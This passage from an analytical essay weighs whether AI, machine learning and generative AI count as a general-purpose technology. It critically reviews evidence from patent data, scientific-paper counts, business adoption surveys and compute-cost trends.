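Hötte and colleagues included climate patents because they expected them to be diverse, and they read the high scores for climate and biochemistry as a sign that their generality measures work. They also warn that co-classification is hard to compare across technologies. They selected the comparison groups by patent code, and examiners add climate codes as tags to patents that already have ordinary codes, so a climate patent belongs to at least two sections almost by definition.

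The measures can identify a fast-growing but narrow field, such as wireless communications. However, they cannot show whether a field such as AI is one technology with many uses or a broad label for many technologies.

### Invention and adoption

Patent data also leave out firms that only adopt a technology, and a patent that no company ever uses counts as much as any other. Some inventions are unsuitable for patents, and in some industries firms prefer other forms of protection.

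The study also covers only patents granted in the United States, and Chinese applicants hold just 1% to 2% of those in each set. Its data end in 2019, before the boom in generative AI. *A Global Dataset Mapping the AI Innovation* (2025) cites a 2024 update of the patent office's AI dataset, which researchers could now use to extend at least one of the four sets.

Evidence on industries gives weaker support for the claim that AI is widely used. Vannuccini and Prytkova (2021), in *Artificial Intelligence's New Clothes?*, report results from a study by Prytkova that compared AI with other information and communication technologies. Between the periods 1977–1990 and 2005–2020, AI gained links to more new industries than any of the others, but its links were the weakest on average. Vannuccini and Prytkova conclude that AI has many uses without being widely used, a distinction they take from the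 economist Clifford Bekar and colleagues.

They support this with figures on adoption. In 2019 AI jobs made up 2.4% of US postings in the information sector, the highest share of any sector. In a US Census Bureau survey covering 2017, only 2.8% of firms were using or testing machine learning, though another 18% did not know whether they were. These figures are now old, and by 2025 the share of AI postings in the information sector was more than five times as high.

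### One technology or a system?

Vannuccini and Prytkova raise the more basic objection that AI is a system of algorithms, computing hardware and data, while the concept of a general-purpose technology was meant for an individual technology. They therefore call the label premature and think it may turn out to be wrong. Newer adoption figures cannot settle this objection.

They argue that the cycle of innovation between producers and users works differently in AI. In the standard theory, one central technology is connected to each industry that uses it. In AI, different users push for improvements in different parts of the system. Makers of self-driving cars need accurate algorithms and fast chips that do not drain the battery. Drug companies want algorithms whose results they can explain, and they need access to medical data, which depends on privacy law. Progress in one part can depend on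 progress in another, so it is difficult to say which technology is improving.

They also apply a criterion from Bekar and colleagues, that a general-purpose technology has no close substitutes. They argue that AI fails this test because most firms could return to older software or human staff. The test is demanding for a young technology. Factories could still have run on steam in 1900, so the test would also have excluded electricity during its first decades in industry.

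Vannuccini and Prytkova propose describing AI as a "large technical system", a concept the historian Thomas Hughes developed for networks such as electricity supply. Such a system grows through companies and institutions that connect its parts, and a part that falls behind holds back the rest. The journal version of their paper, *Artificial Intelligence's new clothes?* (2024), develops this view and compares AI with infrastructure such as the internet.

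The comparison with the internet weakens the objection that AI is a system, because the internet is also a common example of a general-purpose technology. So is electricity, which depended on generators, power lines and motors made by different firms. Goldfarb and colleagues defended their machine-learning cluster on similar grounds. Hötte and colleagues cite Petralia for the view that general-purpose technologies are networks with "underlying principles and mutual dependencies", which would mean that AI can be both a system and a general-purpose technology.

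If a cluster of technologies can count as a general-purpose technology, there needs to be a rule for what belongs in it, or climate technology would qualify too. One possible rule is that the technologies must share a technical principle. Machine learning methods do, since they all learn patterns from data, but the patent-office set also includes planning, knowledge processing and specialised hardware. This favours testing machine learning by itself, as Goldfarb and colleagues did, over testing everything called AI.

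The patent evidence also misses parts of the system that Vannuccini and Prytkova describe. The keyword list has almost no terms for hardware. The patent office's program does look for AI hardware, but no patent count can measure the supply of data, which is the remaining part of the system.

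## Scientific papers and the evidence on generative AI

Scientific papers also show how a technology spreads. Each paper has a date, a field and a summary of its methods, so researchers can count how often a technique from computer science appears in medicine or chemistry. These counts measure only the technique's spread among researchers. A hospital that buys software for reading scans usually publishes nothing about it, and many published methods are never used outside research.

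Two studies made such counts for AI several years before ChatGPT. One tracked machine learning across the sciences, and the other almost entirely within computer science.

### Machine learning outside computer science

Cockburn, Henderson and Stern (2019), in *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Innovation*, divided AI into three fields. Symbolic systems apply rules that people have written, as early programs for medical diagnosis did. Robotics covers machines that sense and react to their surroundings. Learning systems, such as neural networks, find patterns in data. This division let Cockburn and colleagues compare learning systems, which they expected to be a general-purpose technology, with two fields of AI that they thought probably were not.

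They searched the Web of Science, a database of academic publications, with a list of keywords for each field, and kept 95,840 papers from 1990 to 2015. Learning accounted for 61% of them, robotics for 22% and symbolic systems for about 12%. After 2009, learning papers outside computer science more than doubled in seven years, to just under half of all AI papers. By 2015, nearly two-thirds of AI papers were outside computer science, an estimate extrapolated from nine months of data.

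The table shows the number of learning and robotics papers in two three-year periods.

| Field | Learning, 2004–06 | Learning, 2013–15 | Growth | Robotics, 2004–06 | Robotics, 2013–15 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuroscience | 271 | 970 | 258% | 31 | 139 | 348% |
| Biology | 258 | 600 | 133% | 33 | 65 | 97% |
| Medicine | 231 | 516 | 123% | 69 | 83 | 20% |
| Materials science | 209 | 429 | 105% | 36 | 225 | 525% |
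| Radiology | 94 | 186 | 98% | 47 | 25 | −47% |
| Energy | 172 | 272 | 58% | 6 | 18 | 200% |
| Chemistry | 325 | 490 | 51% | 24 | 92 | 283% |
| Economics | 292 | 423 | 45% | 10 | 12 | 20% |
| Telecommunications | 291 | 404 | 39% | 653 | 401 | −39% |
| Physics | 343 | 388 | 13% | 52 | 122 | 135% |
| Mathematics | 417 | 414 | −1% | 45 | 80 | 78% |
| Computer science | 3,889 | 4,582 | 18% | 1,431 | 1,322 | −8% |

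In total, learning papers in the eleven fields outside computer science grew by 75%, and robotics papers by 25%. The robotics figure is low because telecommunications had about two-thirds of those robotics papers at the start, and its number then fell by more than a third. In the other ten fields, robotics papers grew by 144% and learning papers by 79%. The case that learning was the more general technology therefore rests on its having far more papers in almost every field, rather than on faster growth.

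The counts also don't account for the total number of papers published in each field. If medical journals published more papers of every kind in 2015 than in 2005, part of the growth in the count for medicine comes from that overall increase rather than from AI.

Among 13,615 US patents from 1990 to 2014, however, robotics had the largest share, at 40%, and learning had 28%. Computing categories accounted for 77% of the patents and medicine for 2%. Part of this concentration probably comes from the search, which relied heavily on the patent office's own class for AI. Learning patents had begun to grow faster by the end of the period, and Cockburn and colleagues expected more to appear as the patent office worked through applications. Their study provides evidence on growth and spread, but it did not examine the third criterion, whether progress in machine learning led to inventions in other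 fields. They thought it was probably far too early to look.

### Deep learning within computer science

Klinger, Mateos-Garcia and Stathoulopoulos (2018), in *Deep learning, deep change?*, analysed about 134,000 papers in computer science and statistical machine learning from arXiv, a website where scientists post their work, often before a journal publishes it. They used a program to find groups of words that tend to occur together. Two of the 28 groups contained terms such as "deep learning" and "neural network". They classified a paper as deep learning if its summary contained enough words from either group, and about 15,000 papers, or 11%, met this test. The method needs no keyword list, but the researchers still had to choose the two groups and the cut-off.

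They then set one test for each criterion. For ongoing improvement, they checked whether deep learning was growing, and found that its share of papers rose from 3% before 2012 to 15% afterwards. For wide use, they looked at the 35 largest subjects and found that the share rose in nearly all of them. For innovation in the fields that use the technology, they compared deep learning's share of all papers in a subject with its share of the most-cited quarter. In most subjects, its share was higher among the most-cited papers, and this pattern became clearer over time.

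Using shares solves the denominator problem. But the "new fields" are nearly all branches of computer science, and most deep-learning papers stayed in a few of them, such as computer vision and machine learning. The citation test does not identify who is citing, so a deep-learning paper could do well on it because other deep-learning researchers cite it. Klinger and colleagues acknowledge that citations may show only that a paper attracted attention. They also tested no other technology, and a passing fashion in computer science could have met all three conditions for a few years.

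The two studies disagree about what counts as deep learning. Klinger and colleagues found that computer vision was one of its main applications, and they point out that Cockburn and colleagues had classified vision papers separately from deep learning.

### Machine learning as a method of invention

Machine learning may have spread through the sciences because it is an "invention of a method of invention", a tool that makes research more productive. The economist Zvi Griliches used the phrase in 1957 for hybrid corn. Breeders could repeat the same method of crossing plants to develop a variety for each region, so the method was far more valuable than any single variety. Cockburn and colleagues give a modern example, Atomwise, a company that uses neural networks to predict which molecules might work as drugs. When they wrote, no drug found this way had reached the market.

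A technology can be a method of invention, a general-purpose technology, both or neither. Functional MRI changed how scientists study the brain but has little use elsewhere, so Cockburn and colleagues class it as a method of invention that is not general-purpose. They class self-driving vehicles as general-purpose but not a method of invention, since robots that react to their surroundings could spread through many industries without changing how anyone does research. An industrial robot that repeats one task is neither. They think deep learning could be both, as digital computing was.

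They reached this classification by argument, and their paper counts cannot confirm it. A biology paper that uses a neural network fits either idea, as does a job advertisement for a biologist who can build such a network.

Data on research productivity would help to show whether machine learning is a method of invention or only a general-purpose technology. If it is a method of invention, laboratories that use it should get more inventions from the same staff and money than they would without it. If it is only a general-purpose technology, many industries will still invent products around it, but each invention will take about as much research as before. This matters for growth because reducing the research needed for each invention can raise productivity growth for as long as people keep inventing.

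### How widely firms use generative AI

Generative AI produces text, images, computer code and other material. It came into wide public use with ChatGPT in late 2022, after the period covered by the main tests of machine learning. Calvino, Haerle and Liu concluded in *Is generative AI a General Purpose Technology?* (OECD, June 2025) that it has "considerable potential to qualify" as one. Baily, Byrne and colleagues went further in *Generative AI at the Crossroads* (2025), writing that generative AI has the characteristics of both a general-purpose technology and a method of invention. The abstract of their journal version, *The Potential for Sustained Productivity Impetus from GenAI* (2026), is more cautious and refers to "suggestive evidence".

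Both papers mainly describe evidence. Calvino and colleagues call their new analysis descriptive, and Baily and colleagues call theirs a qualitative assessment. A formal test would apply the same measures to other technologies and compare the results, as Goldfarb and colleagues did with job postings.

For evidence of wide use, Calvino and colleagues counted generative AI patents from 2000 to 2023 by intended application. According to a summary by the marketing news site PPC Land, the patents covered more than 21 areas. The counts were very uneven, with 32,780 in software, 5,994 in life and medical sciences, 5,473 in business solutions and 1,420 in banking and finance. A patent also shows only where its inventor expected a technology to be useful.

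Business surveys measure use more directly. PPC Land reports from the same paper that 8% of firms across OECD countries used AI in 2023. In the European Union, the figure was 13.5% in 2024. Baily and colleagues cite a US Census Bureau survey in which about 17% of American firms used AI in March 2026, whereas the consultancy McKinsey reported 88% in November 2025. They attribute much of the gap to the samples, since the Census Bureau surveys a representative 200,000 firms, few of them large, while McKinsey's respondents come mostly from big corporations. Both surveys include AI other than generative AI, and in both, use is particularly high in the information sector, where many people write software.

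Gallup found that half of American workers had used AI at work by the end of 2025, but only 13% used it every day. Anthropic's study of conversations with its chatbot Claude, which Baily and colleagues also cite, found that computing occupations used it most relative to their size, followed closely by scientists. Occupations with 87.6% of US employment had a share of conversations about equal to or smaller than their share of jobs. The study covers one company's product and dates from early 2025, but its results are consistent with the business surveys, which also showed use spreading unevenly.

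The Census Bureau's 17% is well above the 2.8% it found for machine learning in 2017. The newer question covers all AI, but the change in wording alone probably doesn't explain such a large increase. Generative AI therefore has a better claim to wide use than machine learning had in 2019, although most firms in the survey still did not use it.

### Better models and cheaper computing

Calvino and colleagues cite the growth of training compute, the amount of calculation used to build a model, as part of their evidence that the technology keeps improving. Training compute grew 4.4-fold a year between 2010 and May 2024, compared with 1.5-fold before 2010, according to PPC Land. But compute is an input, so if a developer gets a better model by using four times as much of it, the technology has become more capable but not more efficient.

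Baily and colleagues use a stricter standard by asking whether the same spending now buys more. They cite an estimate that better algorithms halved the cost of training a comparable model about every eight months through 2024. Hardware also became cheaper. A $349 graphics processor performed 0.3 trillion calculations a second in 2007, and a $299 one performed 15.1 trillion in 2024. The price of a trillion calculations a second fell from about $1,160 to $20, or by roughly a fifth each year. The Blackwell chips that Nvidia introduced in 2024 produced about four times as much text as the previous generation for similar electricity use.

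Generative AI has improved so quickly that early results look dated. Calvino and colleagues reported that the 2023 model GPT-4 correctly answered 40% of the mathematics questions in an international test for school students. In 2026, Baily and colleagues listed competition-level mathematics among the tasks that generative AI had taken on, and noted that researchers keep having to write harder tests. The evidence for ongoing improvement is much stronger than the evidence for the other two criteria, but the same could be said of many digital technologies that are not general-purpose.

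### Inventions by the industries that use AI

Many of Baily and colleagues' examples of follow-on invention come from software and AI companies rather than from application sectors. They count ChatGPT as a follow-on innovation because it gave the public an easy way to use OpenAI's models. They also list Google's NotebookLM, which answers questions about a user's documents, and programming assistants such as GitHub Copilot and Claude Code. These products help AI reach more users, but systems that predict when factory machines will fail, and agents that handle appointments and insurance claims in health care, are closer to the theory. Baily and colleagues describe what such tools do but do not measure how many firms have introduced them or what those firms have gained.

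Calvino and colleagues looked for follow-on invention in patent citations. According to PPC Land, more than 80% of generative AI patents from 2010 to 2020 were cited within three years, and patents published in 2018 were cited in 34 technology fields, including medical technology and transport. They also looked for cases in which a generative AI patent led to an invention outside AI, and a later generative AI patent built on that invention. The number of such cases grew between 2010 and 2022. This is closer to a test of the theory's innovation cycle than any count of users. But the number tends to rise whenever patenting increases, so the trend needs to be compared with trends in other technologies.

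The citations also mostly concern an older kind of generative AI. WIPO's *Patent Trends Update in GenAI* (2026) counts patent families, groups of patents that cover one invention. In 2023 there were 2,370 new families for generative adversarial networks, an earlier technique used mainly to create images, and 881 for large language models, the technology behind ChatGPT. In 2025 there were 5,245 for generative adversarial networks and about 14,100 for large language models. Citations to patents from before 2021 therefore provide little evidence about the technology that most firms now mean by generative AI.

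The total number of generative AI patent families roughly doubled, from 18,862 in 2024 to 37,808 in 2025. SoftBank, a Japanese investor, published nearly 3,000 of them in 2025, about a sixth of the increase. The list of other owners is more useful evidence for the third criterion. State Grid Corporation of China, an electricity company, had 1,144 families by 2025, three-quarters of them published in the last two years. WIPO links its patents to uses such as running the grid and predicting maintenance needs. The insurer Ping An, a second Chinese electricity company and the German manufacturer Bosch are also among the 25 largest owners.

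These companies use AI in other businesses, so their patents are real signs of invention in application sectors. It is less clear how much of that invention reaches customers. Inventors in China account for about three-quarters of the patent families published in 2024 and 2025, and they usually file only at home. Publication in more than one jurisdiction is a common sign that the owner expects an invention to be commercially valuable, but in 2025 only 9% of all generative AI families had been published that widely. Many of the families are also too recent for their owners to have filed abroad.

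### Generative AI in research

Baily and colleagues argue that generative AI is also a method of invention because it can help researchers repair imperfect images, analyse large collections of text, simulate experiments and write up results. They acknowledge that the time spent checking AI-written drafts may cancel out the time saved. Their indicators show that researchers are interested in AI but do not show that AI has made researchers more productive.

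One indicator is an index of AI patents in the United States, which rose by about 50%. The rise began in 2018 and was complete by 2019, three years before ChatGPT. The index also counts inventions in AI, but if AI is a method of invention, the number of inventions made with AI should rise. Another indicator is the number of public companies that mention AI within ten words of terms such as "research" or "discover" in calls with investors, which rose sharply to about 60 a quarter in 2023. This number would include a company that says it is funding research into AI as well as one that uses AI to find a new material.

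In the WIPO data, patent families on generative AI for molecules, genes and proteins fell from 523 in 2023 to 397 in 2024, then rose to 766 in 2025. The 2025 count was only 2% of that year's total, even though a new method of invention might be most valuable in this field. This small share does not rule out a large effect on research, because a laboratory that discovers a drug with AI may patent only the drug.

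### Bresnahan's argument about users

Bresnahan doubts that AI can become a general-purpose technology without further invention by others. In *What innovation paths for AI to become a GPT?* (2024), he writes that early commercial uses were "narrow but extremely profitable". He argues that similar uses throughout the economy would cause a growth boom, but that reaching many more industries will require further innovation. Baily and colleagues summarise his evidence as showing that adoption was concentrated in firms with little need to reorganise, such as those that had been digital since their founding.

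The newer evidence fits much of this argument. The information sector still leads in the use of AI, and large firms use it much more than small ones. *AI, human capital and productivity* (Calvino, 2026) reports results from business surveys in 15 countries, mostly from before generative AI was common. Within the same sector, firms with at least 250 employees were more likely to use AI than the smallest firms. The gap ranged from 5 percentage points in Korea to 37 in Belgium.

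Firms that used AI were more productive on average, but much of the advantage disappeared once researchers accounted for skilled staff and other digital technology. The remaining advantage was statistically significant in only two countries. Calvino suggests that this is because more digital and competitive firms were more likely to adopt AI. That explanation did not fit French firms that developed their own AI, as Bresnahan would expect if the gains go to firms that innovate. The surveys cannot establish that AI caused the difference.

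Generative AI might weaken Bresnahan's argument, because an office worker can use a chatbot without waiting for the employer to redesign anything. Half of American workers had tried AI at work within about three years of ChatGPT's release. But Baily and colleagues cite a 2025 McKinsey survey in which 80% of firms using generative AI saw no tangible effect on company-wide earnings. In their case studies of health care, finance and electricity, firms were experimenting with ways to cut costs, but regulation, expense or a shortage of skills often held them back. Programming, the clearest case of rapid adoption, belongs to the industry that needed the least reorganisation.
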